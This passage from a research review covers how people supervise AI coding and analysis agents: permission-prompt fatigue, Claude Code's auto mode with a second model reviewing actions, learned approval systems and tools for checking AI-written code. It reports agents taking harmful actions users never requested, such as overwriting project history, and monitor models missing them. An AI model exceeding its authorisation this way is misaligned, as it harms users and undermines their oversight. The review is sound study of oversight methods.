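The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives later figures.

| What Claude Code users did | How often | Published |
|---|---|---|
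| Approved everything automatically, new users | About 20% of sessions | February 2026 |
| Approved everything automatically, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% of sessions | February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent, new users | 5% of turns | February 2026 |
| Interrupted the agent, experienced users | About 9% of turns | February 2026 |
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts | August 2026 |
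| Rejected a proposed plan | 39% of plans | August 2026 |
| Started with permission prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions | August 2026 |

Anthropic interprets the first four figures as a change in strategy: experienced users stop approving each action and instead step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it fits the developers described earlier who alternate between watching and waiting. But the people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. An agent that never asks for permission can also do more in a single turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. Neither trend shows that experienced users catch more mistakes.

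The agent can also stop to ask a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But in the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent asked in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted somewhat more often. Their data cover a different group of users and run to September 2026, so the tasks and models may have differed too.

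The 97% approval rate isn't worrying in itself, since most requests are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39% of plans, which give them something to judge. They may reject a plan just to refine it, but they clearly don't agree to everything.

Some developers also admit to approving permission requests carelessly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that prompts defeat the purpose of working faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

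Developers who review code carefully don't seem to be much more careful about permissions. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). Knowing about the risk evidently isn't enough to prevent these approvals, though developers who give agents more freedom may also hear of more incidents.

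### Whether permission prompts catch dangerous commands

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

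The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer with real files to lose, so the 13.6% may be too low for ordinary work. The fall from 17% to 5% also comes from comparing different people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. The results are still strong evidence that many people approve prompts without reading them, and do so more often as the prompts accumulate.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with automatic review. In "auto mode", which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, a second AI model decides whether to allow risky actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, read-only actions and edits inside the project skip this review. For everything else, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, because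 those could sway it toward approval. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Humans refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so also asking them would have added little in this experiment. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

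Automatic review has its own trade-off between stopping too often and too rarely. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, a quick first filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the blocked actions cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, it might take "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

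All these figures come from Anthropic, which benefits when people let its agent run for longer. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but wants more independent evidence that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

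Another way to cut prompts is to limit what the agent can damage. A sandbox keeps the agent away from other files and the network, so it can act freely inside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing works only if somebody has set up the sandbox correctly, and it doesn't help when the task requires access to something outside.

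Users could also set rules in advance, but many seem reluctant to decide beforehand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond their requests, compared with about 60% for people who had to approve every action.

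The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the rule-setters approved the same unrequested actions more often when a prompt appeared. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later instead of assigning everyone at random, and none of the actions involved code. The result may therefore not apply to developers, but it does show that fewer prompts don't automatically lead to more careful decisions.

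### Learning when to ask from past approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that uses its developer's past responses to learn when to stop. The researchers first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom wanted check-ins at key milestones. The users' biggest worry, shared by 13, was subtle bugs that get through review.

Hedwig has two kinds of rules. Hard constraints are strict limits, such as never writing to the folder that holds a live system's settings. An ordinary program enforces them, so the AI model can't overlook or reinterpret them. Behavioural guidance covers softer preferences, such as reusing existing code where possible. Hedwig adds the relevant guidance to the model's instructions at the start of a task, but the model might not follow it.

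If no hard constraint applies, Hedwig gives the proposed action a score between 0 and 1. The score comes from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Here it combines 13 features, including the size of the change, how much else it could affect, whether it involves security, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. Each feature has a weight, which Hedwig adjusts after every decision by the developer. The score leads to one of three outcomes:

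- Above 0.90, the action goes ahead and appears only in the summary at the end of the session.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it goes ahead, but Hedwig marks it for the developer to inspect after the run.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

The middle band is very wide. If the score accurately estimates the chance that the developer would approve, they would reject an action scoring 0.25 three times out of four, yet Hedwig carries it out and mentions it afterwards. That may be fine for an edit that is easy to undo but not for deleting data, and Hedwig doesn't yet take reversibility into account. Developers therefore need hard constraints to protect anything they must not lose.

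Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive, and trained Hedwig on 20 made-up decisions for each. For comparison, they gave Claude Code written instructions stating the same preferences. Another AI model judged which operations each invented developer would want to check.

| Agent and invented developer | Stops | Wanted stops made | Unwanted stops |
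|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig, cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Claude Code, cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig, permissive | 4 | None wanted | 4 |
| Claude Code, permissive | 0 | None wanted | 0 |

Hedwig stopped at everything the cautious developer was supposed to care about, while Claude Code didn't stop for two changes it had been told to raise. But Hedwig also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Each result comes from a single run, and no real developer took part, so the test can't show whether the stops would save time or help developers catch defects.

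According to the paper, a positive shift in a learned weight makes automatic approval more likely. But in a separate demonstration, the weight for risky types of change shifted up for the cautious developer and down for the permissive one, the reverse of what their preferences should have produced. Either the paper misstates what the sign of a shift means, or the system adjusted that weight in the wrong direction.

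A bigger problem for any such system is that developers may approve actions without looking at them. Hedwig treats approval of at least 90% of past actions as a sign that a developer wants fewer check-ins. A developer who approved 97%, the average for Claude Code's prompts, would pass that threshold whether they did so out of trust or fatigue. Hedwig would then check in less often, giving the developer fewer chances to correct it. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Hedwig does record how carefully a developer reviews changes, and developers can withdraw the trust it has learned for one part of a project. Nobody has yet tested whether either safeguard is enough.

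*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) takes its training examples from agents' questions instead of users' approvals. The researchers found moments in Baumann and colleagues' session logs when an agent had stopped to ask the user something, and kept only the questions whose answers the agent needed to make progress. They removed each question and its answer, then trained a second model, called a sentinel, to recognize from the earlier part of the session that the agent needed help. These examples are probably better evidence that a stop was useful than a click on "approve", but, as with Aporia's Decision Bank, they cover only the gaps that an agent noticed.

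## Looking at intermediate results

When an agent stops for a check, the user can read its code or look at what the code did to real data. Looking at the results is often quicker, and people who can't read code can do it too. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' systems, the AI sometimes ignored the editable assumptions when it wrote the code. A table produced by the program avoids this problem because it shows what the code actually did. But it reveals a fault only if the data include a case that the code gets wrong.

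### What six rows can hide

Suppose the gym wants to know its takings for the day. Each booking names a class, and a separate price list gives $10 for "Yoga" and $12 for "Spinning". The AI writes two lines:

```python
priced = bookings.merge(prices, on="class")
takings = priced["price"].sum()
```

The first line joins the two tables by looking up each booking's class in the price list and adding the price. By default, `merge` drops any booking whose class isn't on the list. The second line adds up the prices. Here is what the code does on two days with six bookings each:

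| Member | Monday's class | Price after join | Tuesday's class | Price after join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yoga | $10 | Yoga | $10 |
| Ben | Spinning | $12 | Yoga | $10 |
| Chloe | Yoga | $10 | Spinning | $12 |
| Dev | Yoga | $10 | Spin | Row missing |
| Eve | Spinning | $12 | Yoga | $10 |
| Finn | Yoga | $10 | Yoga | $10 |
| Takings | | $64 | | $52 |

On Tuesday, somebody at the desk typed "Spin", so Dev's booking disappeared and the total came out $12 too low. A user probably won't notice the error from the total alone, because $52 looks as reasonable as $64. A user who opens the joined table can notice that six rows have become five, without knowing anything about `merge`.

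On Monday, the same faulty code gives the right answer, and every row the user could inspect is correct. To find the problem, they would have to know how `merge` works or try a booking with a misspelt class.

Larger tables make this harder because an interface usually displays only a few rows. If 1% of bookings have a misspelt class, six randomly chosen rows have about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one. The user would need to look at about 300 rows for a 95% chance of seeing one. A row count is much more efficient, since a fall from 10,000 to 9,900 reveals the problem immediately. But it wouldn't help if the code kept Dev's row and set the price to zero. The user also has to know what count to expect, because some steps, such as filters, should remove rows.

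### Live values beside the code

Programmers can print intermediate values, but they have to decide which ones, add the print commands and run the program again. A live programming editor automatically runs the program whenever the code changes and displays the values beside each line.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether a live display of a program's values helps people judge AI-written code. Their editor, LEAP, offers five AI suggestions for each request, and the programmer can preview any of them with live values. Of the 17 participants, 15 were students and two were professional engineers. Eight used the live display, while the other nine had to run the code and print values themselves.

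Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks with prepared suggestions, and then did a longer task with their own prompts. The first task was to find the most common pair of adjacent letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of its five suggestions was correct. The second was to calculate statistics about dogs of three sizes, filling in missing values with the average for each size. Two of its five suggestions were correct.

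Three of the nine people without the display submitted a wrong solution to the letter task without realising it. In the dog task, three of the nine ran out of time before working out which suggestions were correct. Nobody with the display failed in either way.

Neither difference is statistically significant (*p* = .206 for each task). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with it. Comparing people instead of tasks gives a *p*-value of about .03, but this is less convincing than it sounds because it treats two different failures as one and the test was chosen after the results were known.

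The evidence for how the display helped is stronger. In the letter task, two pairs in the string were tied for most common, and five of the eight people with the display noticed this from the intermediate values. Only one person without the display found the problem this way. Of the three people who missed it, one never ran the code and the other two ran only one suggestion. One of the three relied partly on a code comment that wrongly stated that ties were resolved alphabetically. If the string had contained a single most common pair, the live values would have looked fine, as they did for Monday's bookings.

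The display also replaced some of the reading:

| | With live values | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of time reading suggestions, dog task | 14% | 30% |
| Median share of time reading suggestions, letter task | 25% | 37% |

Only the difference in the dog task was significant (*p* = .02). In that task, people with the display also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt they had done better. Workload ratings for the letter task didn't differ significantly between the groups. Participants said the dog task used unfamiliar library functions, which are hard to understand by reading. They also assumed the dog code had to work only for the table in front of them, whereas they wanted the letter code to work for any string, so they cared more about how it worked.

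Reading less didn't clearly save people time, since total times didn't differ significantly in either task. The display also didn't raise people's confidence. In the letter task, people without it were slightly more confident that their code worked on the example they were given, although this difference could be due to chance.

Ferdowsi and colleagues counted people as successful if they identified what was wrong with a suggestion, even if they ran out of time while fixing it, as some people with the display did. Live values let programmers try a repair quickly, but don't help much if the programmer has no idea what to try. The results are therefore encouraging evidence that the display helps people find defects, but weaker evidence that it helps them end up with correct code. The display also needs a complete program that can run on a small example, which is easier to arrange for a single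 function than for an agent's changes to a large system.

### How analysts combine the steps and the data

Many analysts are more comfortable with tables than with code. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professionals from a large software company judge analyses that an AI had completed. The participants could read the AI's explanation and code, open the original, intermediate and final tables, and look at summary charts of each column.

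The analysts carried out 52 checks. In 41 of them, they began with the procedure, reading the explanation or code to learn what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, an analyst had noticed a possible problem but not yet confirmed it, and on 17 of these they then focused on the data. In the Nivea task described earlier, one analyst realised that the AI hadn't considered Nivea Men, then filtered the original table to investigate. Another found the missing brand by looking through the tables.

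Some of the most efficient checks relied on general knowledge. One analyst thought that 2,800 flights into a city in a day "felt like a lot", and another noticed that a list of Bollywood films included *Jurassic World*. Both could tell that something was wrong without first finding the faulty line of code.

Looking at the data could also falsely reassure people. One task asked how many items bought in November were returned to the seller. The correct answer was the number of different products, but the AI counted units. One analyst looked through the original data but used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The result matched, so the analyst approved it. A check like this can confirm that the AI carried out its procedure, but not that the procedure answers the right question. Deciding what to expect before reading the AI's explanation would make the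 check more independent.

The researchers recorded analysts noticing a possible problem in 34 of the 52 checks, but 39 involved an AI error. Analysts therefore apparently noticed nothing wrong in at least five faulty analyses. The study was designed to learn how analysts check, so it had no comparison group without the tables. The analysts were also working with unfamiliar data, which would make it harder to tell whether a result was sensible.

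Three of them had little trust in the tables or charts because they couldn't tell how the system had made them. Ordinary software had calculated the summary charts directly from the tables, so the charts were probably more reliable than the AI's explanation. Gu and colleagues recommend that users distinguish between what an AI has written and what a tool has calculated, which is difficult unless the interface labels each.

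### Why a diagram may not reveal a missing step

An analysis with many steps can produce more tables than a user wants to open. WaitGPT (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) draws the analysis as a diagram while the code runs. Each box represents a table, an operation such as a filter or join, or a result. A small picture of a table moves between the boxes, and its height changes with the number of rows. In the gym example, the picture would get shorter after Tuesday's join. The user can then open the table, or change the operation's settings and rerun the code without having the AI rewrite everything.

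Xie and colleagues tested the diagram with 12 postgraduate students. Each judged ten AI-written analyses, five with the diagram and five with only the code and its comments. Six of the ten contained a mistake. For each analysis, six people used the diagram and six didn't:

| The AI's mistake | Correct judgements with diagram | Correct judgements without |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted numbers stored as text | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
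| Left out a grouping condition | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Left out a filter | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Didn't remove duplicates, first dataset | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Didn't remove duplicates, second dataset | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Combined values wrongly | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

In total, people judged 24 of 36 faulty analyses correctly with the diagram and 21 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All of the difference came from the sorting task, since people judged 19 of 30 analyses correctly across the other five mistakes with or without the diagram. Xie and colleagues attribute the good result on the sorting task to how convenient it was to inspect the data tables, so the tables may have helped more than the diagram itself.

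Four of the six mistakes were omissions. For these, people made 14 of 24 judgments correctly with the diagram and the same number without it. The diagram probably didn't help because it shows only the steps the code performs. One task asked for the ten highest-paid current employees, and the AI didn't exclude people on leave. To notice this, users had to think of the missing filter themselves. A display could help more by listing the steps the request should require, although the AI may leave the same step out of that list.

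Despite this, 10 of the 12 participants said they were more confident in the results with the diagram. They also reported a lower workload. Tasks took about the same time on average, 141 seconds with the diagram and 136 without. The diagram therefore improved how people felt about checking but did not clearly improve their performance. Tian and colleagues' SQLucid had a similar effect, since its extra views helped people finish more tasks but barely changed their accuracy.

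This may be partly because the picture looks neat. In *Vibe Analysis*, Spivak, Krishna and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who make data visualisations and identified checking AI-made charts as a particular challenge. The paper cites earlier research showing that people often treat charts as objective even when they are misleading or wrong. A bar chart of the gym's takings would look just as professional if Dev's booking were missing.

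WaitGPT creates its diagram from the code with fixed rules, so a language model can't add a box for an operation that isn't in the code. But the rules cover only certain operations, and the diagram may label a custom function "lambda function" without showing what it does. One participant asked what would happen if the AI made a mistake in a detail that the diagram left out. In BobFlow, a system by Bai, Huang and Li, the person and the agent work on a diagram of the data's path instead of a script. This should make the diagram and the program less likely to differ, though both would still lack any filter that was left out.

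### Asking a second AI about a long run

A coding agent can work for so long that even a diagram of every operation would be hard to read. MUSE (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI to organise the log of an agent that cleans data and trains prediction models. It divides the log into stages, and the user moves a slider to choose how much detail to see, from a stage's title to its code and output. MUSE also marks stages that look suspicious.

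To ask about a stage, the user drags it into the chat. MUSE finds the relevant files and log entries and adds them to the question, so the user doesn't have to describe which stage they mean. For instance, someone forecasting a shop's sales might drag in a summary that mentions a strong yearly pattern and ask whether the pattern holds for every product. The original agent can keep working while MUSE answers.

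To check a result, the user highlights it and chooses "Help me verify". MUSE then proposes several plans, such as recalculating a score from the saved predictions. The user picks one, and MUSE writes and runs a separate script that leaves the agent's own results unchanged. This helps people who don't know what to check or how.

The choice of plan matters a lot, though. Suppose the agent accidentally tests its forecasting model on sales figures it also used for training. The model will look more accurate than it is, and recalculating its score from the same files will produce the same misleading number. MUSE also reads the agent's reports, so it may repeat a misunderstanding in them. Running the check separately protects the agent's files but doesn't make the check fully independent.

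Chen, Tong and colleagues compared three interfaces in a study of 15 people from a range of academic fields. Five people used the agent's raw log, five used layered summaries with warnings, and five used MUSE. Each person had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription.

| | Raw log | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
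| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Average number of warnings resolved | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Average confidence rating | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

MUSE was significantly faster than the raw log (*p* = .035) but not significantly faster than the summaries (*p* = .875). All seven failures in the study happened when somebody reached the 30-minute limit, and three people account for all five failures with the raw log. The first row is therefore better evidence that those three needed more time than that they missed errors and approved faulty work.

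People resolved significantly more warnings with MUSE than with the summaries (*p* = .012), probably because they could request a repair directly from the warning. But they didn't complete more tasks correctly. Either the extra repairs had little effect on the result, or the study's standard for a correct task was too broad to detect the improvement. An AI generated the warnings, so resolving one doesn't necessarily fix a real defect. Participants were more likely to act on warnings with an obvious repair than on ones that required them to understand the data.

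The confidence ratings are a poor guide to success. People with the raw log gave higher ratings than people with the summaries, although they completed far fewer tasks. The groups were tiny, so that difference may not mean much. MUSE users were the most confident, but they used the verification feature only five times in ten tasks, so it can't explain much of the improvement in speed or confidence.

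The agents rarely crashed. More often, they produced results that seemed complete but rested on questionable assumptions or unsuitable ways of processing the data. MUSE checks for such problems using a fixed list of warning signs, which Chen, Tong and colleagues acknowledge doesn't cover every kind of error. Users who see no warning may therefore trust the results more than they should.

*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for analyses that split into several lines of investigation. The system draws each column of the data as a line through the steps that use it, so an analyst can trace a finding back to its source. The analyst can also click on a finding to have the agent pursue or ignore it. Participants gave the system an average usability score of 87 out of 100, but usability ratings don't measure whether they would catch more errors with it.

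### Maps of a changing program

Ordinary software may have no table to inspect, so some researchers draw the program's structure instead. *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps a program's main parts and their connections after each edit by an agent, using colour to mark what was added, modified or removed. If a developer asks for a confirmation email and the map shows changes to the payment system, they know where to look more closely.

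Twelve developers used Rasoi on their own projects for a week. It helped them see whether changes stayed within the request, notice unexpected restructuring and understand how the changed parts fitted into the whole. This is useful evidence, but the study didn't compare Rasoi with a plain list of changed files, which might also have revealed the edit to the payment system.

A map like this is unlikely to reveal the gym's `<=`, because the parts of the program are connected in the same way whether the comparison is right or wrong. Rasoi also deliberately shows only the main modules and explicit relationships, because, as Sahni and colleagues point out, AI-made diagrams of large programs easily become cluttered. Simplifying the map may save reading time, but it can also leave out the change that matters.

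*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) adds a graph of the project to the programmer's editor. People with and without the graph scored similarly on the main measure of project understanding, but those with it understood more about how the parts were related. They still used conventional tools to verify the agent's work. *CG-Diff* (2026) arranges changed functions by which ones call which. Seven developers compared it with GitHub's standard view. The researchers told them the goal was to learn how they made sense of a change, not how many issues they could find, so the study can't show whether the arrangement helps people catch defects.

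### Highlighting code that may need editing

Another way to limit how much code people have to read is to mark the few places most likely to be wrong. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* that highlighting the tokens to which the language model gave the lowest probability didn't help.

They compared it with no highlighting and with a second method, which highlighted the tokens programmers were most likely to change. To build the second method, they had nine other programmers repair the same AI-written code, six per task, and scored each token by the share of those six who had edited it. Thirty programmers then took part in the main experiment.

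Highlighting tokens that were likely to be edited helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes. Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over plain code on a variety of measures, because a low probability often means only that there were several good options. For instance, a model may be unsure what to call a function when any of several names would work. In one example, the low-probability highlight fell on a function's name, while the likely-edit highlight fell on a `1` that should have been `-1`.

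Vasconcelos and colleagues report benefits in speed and in where people made their edits. They also measured how many tests the code passed, but they report no benefit in correctness. The better method also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers already knew where other people had repaired the same code. A real tool would have to predict where new code needs repair, perhaps from records of past edits, and would make more mistakes.

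Those mistakes could cause serious problems if programmers stop reading code that isn't highlighted. If most programmers overlook the gym's `<=`, the records will show few edits to it, so the tool will leave it unmarked. HiLDe partly avoids this problem because it explains how the alternatives would behave instead of predicting what people will edit. Even so, it is safer to use highlighting to decide what to read first than to skip the rest of the code.

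## Checking behaviour with examples, tests and readable descriptions

With live values and highlighted code, the user still has to think of the case that would expose a mistake, which for the gym's program is two back-to-back classes. Some tools choose the case themselves and ask the user what should happen in it, rather than whether the whole program is right. For the gym, a tool might ask, "Yoga runs from 9 to 10 and spinning from 10 to 11. Should the timetable show one block?" Someone at the front desk can answer that without reading any code.

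Two things can go wrong. The tool may never ask about the case that matters, and the user may give the wrong answer.

### Narrowing down candidate programs

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, present TiCoder, which has a language model write many programs for the same request and uses the user's answers to choose between them:

1. The user describes a function. The model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each pairing an input with an expected output.
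2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the candidates most evenly, and asks whether the expected output is right.
4. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Undefined" is for inputs the function was never meant to handle. In one version of the tool, a user who answers "fail" can also supply the right output.
5. TiCoder discards every candidate that disagrees with the answer. "Undefined" removes nothing.
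6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It then returns the remaining candidates, along with the tests the user approved.

To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many candidates pass it and how many fail it, and divides the smaller number by the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test on which all the candidates agree scores 0.

This invented example has four candidates for the gym's program. A is the faulty program shown earlier, and B is the one the gym wants. C and D also make a different mistake, ending a merged block when its last booking ends even if an earlier booking runs longer.

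| Bookings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 and 10–12 | 9–12 | 9–12 | 9–12 | 9–12 |
| 9–10 and 10–11 | 9–11 | 9–10, 10–11 | 9–11 | 9–10, 10–11 |
| 9–12 and 10–11 | 9–12 | 9–12 | 9–11 | 9–11 |

A test that expects 9–12 from the first pair of bookings scores 0, so there is no reason for TiCoder to ask about it. A test that expects 9–11 from the second pair scores 1, because A and C pass it while B and D fail it. The user answers "fail", which removes A and C. TiCoder then asks whether the third pair should give 9–12. The user answers "pass", which removes D and leaves B.

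### What happened when programmers used TiCoder

Fifteen programmers from Microsoft and universities each did three short Python tasks. Each task came with four faulty programs written by an AI and the correct solution from the collection that supplied the task. Participants had 15 minutes to identify the correct program or decide that none was correct. One version of the assistant showed all five programs. In the other two, participants first answered questions about two tests, and correct answers removed one or two of the wrong programs.

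| | No questions | User judges an expected output | User supplies the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct evaluations | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |

The percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 attempts, 11 of 13 and 11 of 17. People who judged expected outputs did significantly better than people who got no questions (*p* = .001). People who supplied outputs also did better, but not significantly. Both kinds of question significantly reduced reported workload, while times and confidence didn't differ significantly.

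Having fewer programs to choose from can't explain the whole gain, because it only raises the chance of a correct random guess from 20% with five programs to at most 33% with three. The tests probably also helped people understand the task. Participants without tests had trouble even asking the experimenter about an "increasing contiguous subsequence" until they made up their own example.

One question shows why supplying an output was harder than judging one. The task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the test list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone shown 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the AI had proposed it. However, when both tests in another task proposed a wrong output, everyone who judged them noticed.

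This is good evidence that questions can help, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers chose tests that were certain to eliminate at least one wrong program, and every set of five programs included a correct one. They also ran TiCoder on two collections of programming problems with a simulated user whose answers always matched the correct solution. On one collection, the share of problems for which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct rose from 67% to 82% after one question, but only to 84% after five. The researchers consider the simulated results an upper bound, because real users make mistakes.

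### Examples that separate the candidates

TiCoder is limited to tests that the language model happens to write. In some restricted languages, software can instead calculate an example on which two candidates differ, whenever one exists. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, ECOOP 2026) presents pick, a tool that does this for regular expressions, which describe patterns in text such as valid dates; access policies, which state who may do what; and temporal-logic formulas, which state what must happen over time.

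For example, the regular expression `a*` matches any number of a's, including none, while `a+` requires at least one. They differ only on empty text, so pick would have to prompt the user about that case. A user who compares the expressions by eye may never consider it.

The tool typically starts with about four candidates and shows two examples at a time. The user accepts each example, rejects it or marks it "unsure". pick removes a candidate once it conflicts with two of the user's answers. The final candidate must also match at least one example the user accepted, so it can't win merely because the user rejected everything else. If no candidate survives, the user can revise the request, and pick automatically applies the earlier answers to the new candidates.

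For regular expressions and access policies, the researchers compared three groups of 50 people recruited online. One group chose from the list of candidates without help. The other two used pick, one with the candidates visible and the other with only the examples.

| Problem | Correct from the list alone | Correct with pick, candidates visible | Correct with pick, examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
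| Pattern of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both pick groups did significantly better on the letter pattern, the dates and the accounting policy, and one of them also did significantly better on the times and the grading policy. Showing people the expressions they were choosing between made no significant difference on any problem, so seeing them apparently helped little. Thirteen of the people who had only the list used regular expressions regularly, but none of those thirteen got both the letter pattern and the dates right.

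In the dates problem, no candidate was correct, so the right response was to reject them all. Most people with only the list still picked a wrong expression, usually one of the long ones. Some of the pick users' success on this problem may have come from a greater tendency to reject everything, rather than from recognising that nothing fitted. For the access policies, where a correct candidate always existed, they were two to four times as likely as the others to eliminate every candidate. Wrongly rejecting every policy is still the safer error, because the user has to try again rather than risk using a subtly wrong one.

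The temporal-logic results are harder to interpret. Novices using pick got 56% of problems right, while people trained in temporal logic got about 44% right in two earlier studies. But the trained people had written their own formulas rather than classifying examples. One of the three problems also accounted for most of the difference, and neither group did significantly better on the other two.

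Prasad and colleagues report how many judgements people made but not how long they took, because people working online may have been doing something else as well. On the temporal-logic problems, people who reached the right answer typically classified 8 examples when there were three candidates, 16 when there were seven and 14 when there were nine. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a policy that protects student records, but a lot for a quick search through a text file.

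The method also needs examples that people can judge quickly. Prasad and colleagues left out SQL partly because a query's result makes sense only alongside the data it came from. To decide whether the gym's revenue should be $52 or $64, a user would have to add up the bookings.

### Readable text tied to the code

A description can cover the whole program, while examples cover only a few inputs. Ordinary AI summaries are risky for checking behaviour because they leave out details. For example, the summary "Merges overlapping bookings" fits both the gym's faulty program and the corrected one.

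Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, use a stricter method, in which fixed rules translate the program's structure into English-like text and keep every condition, loop and assignment. For the gym, a line might read, "If merged is not empty and start <= the end of the last block, extend that block," which preserves the `<=` from the code. A language model writes only the parts that would be unreadable if copied directly, mainly short phrases explaining what calls to outside libraries do, and these can still be wrong. The method extends the approach STEPS took with SQL to ordinary Python.

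Long programs are tedious to read in this form, so an AI compares the text with the original request piece by piece and highlights possible mismatches. For example, it might ask whether classes that touch but don't overlap should form one block, since the request didn't specify this. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the text as it is or explain what they want, and the system updates the code. Finally, a checking tool searches for inputs that would violate properties the user has confirmed, such as a sorted list being in order. It searches only up to a set limit, and it can't check whether the property was what the user wanted.

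To find out how many bugs such text could reveal, Yuan and colleagues gave 148 difficult Python tasks to two AI models. Two experienced programmers examined each bug and judged that the faulty behaviour was visible in the text for 156 of 191 bugs from DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 from Claude Opus 4.7. In almost half of the visible cases, the request had left something unspecified and the AI had filled the gap differently from what the task intended. Most of the bugs that weren't visible in the text involved details of Python or its libraries.

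Users may not notice a bug even when it is visible. The two programmers had the failing tests and error messages, so they knew what to look for. Someone reading the gym's text without that help may miss the `<=` just as easily as in the code. The highlighting is supposed to solve this, so the method depends heavily on the AI that decides what to highlight.

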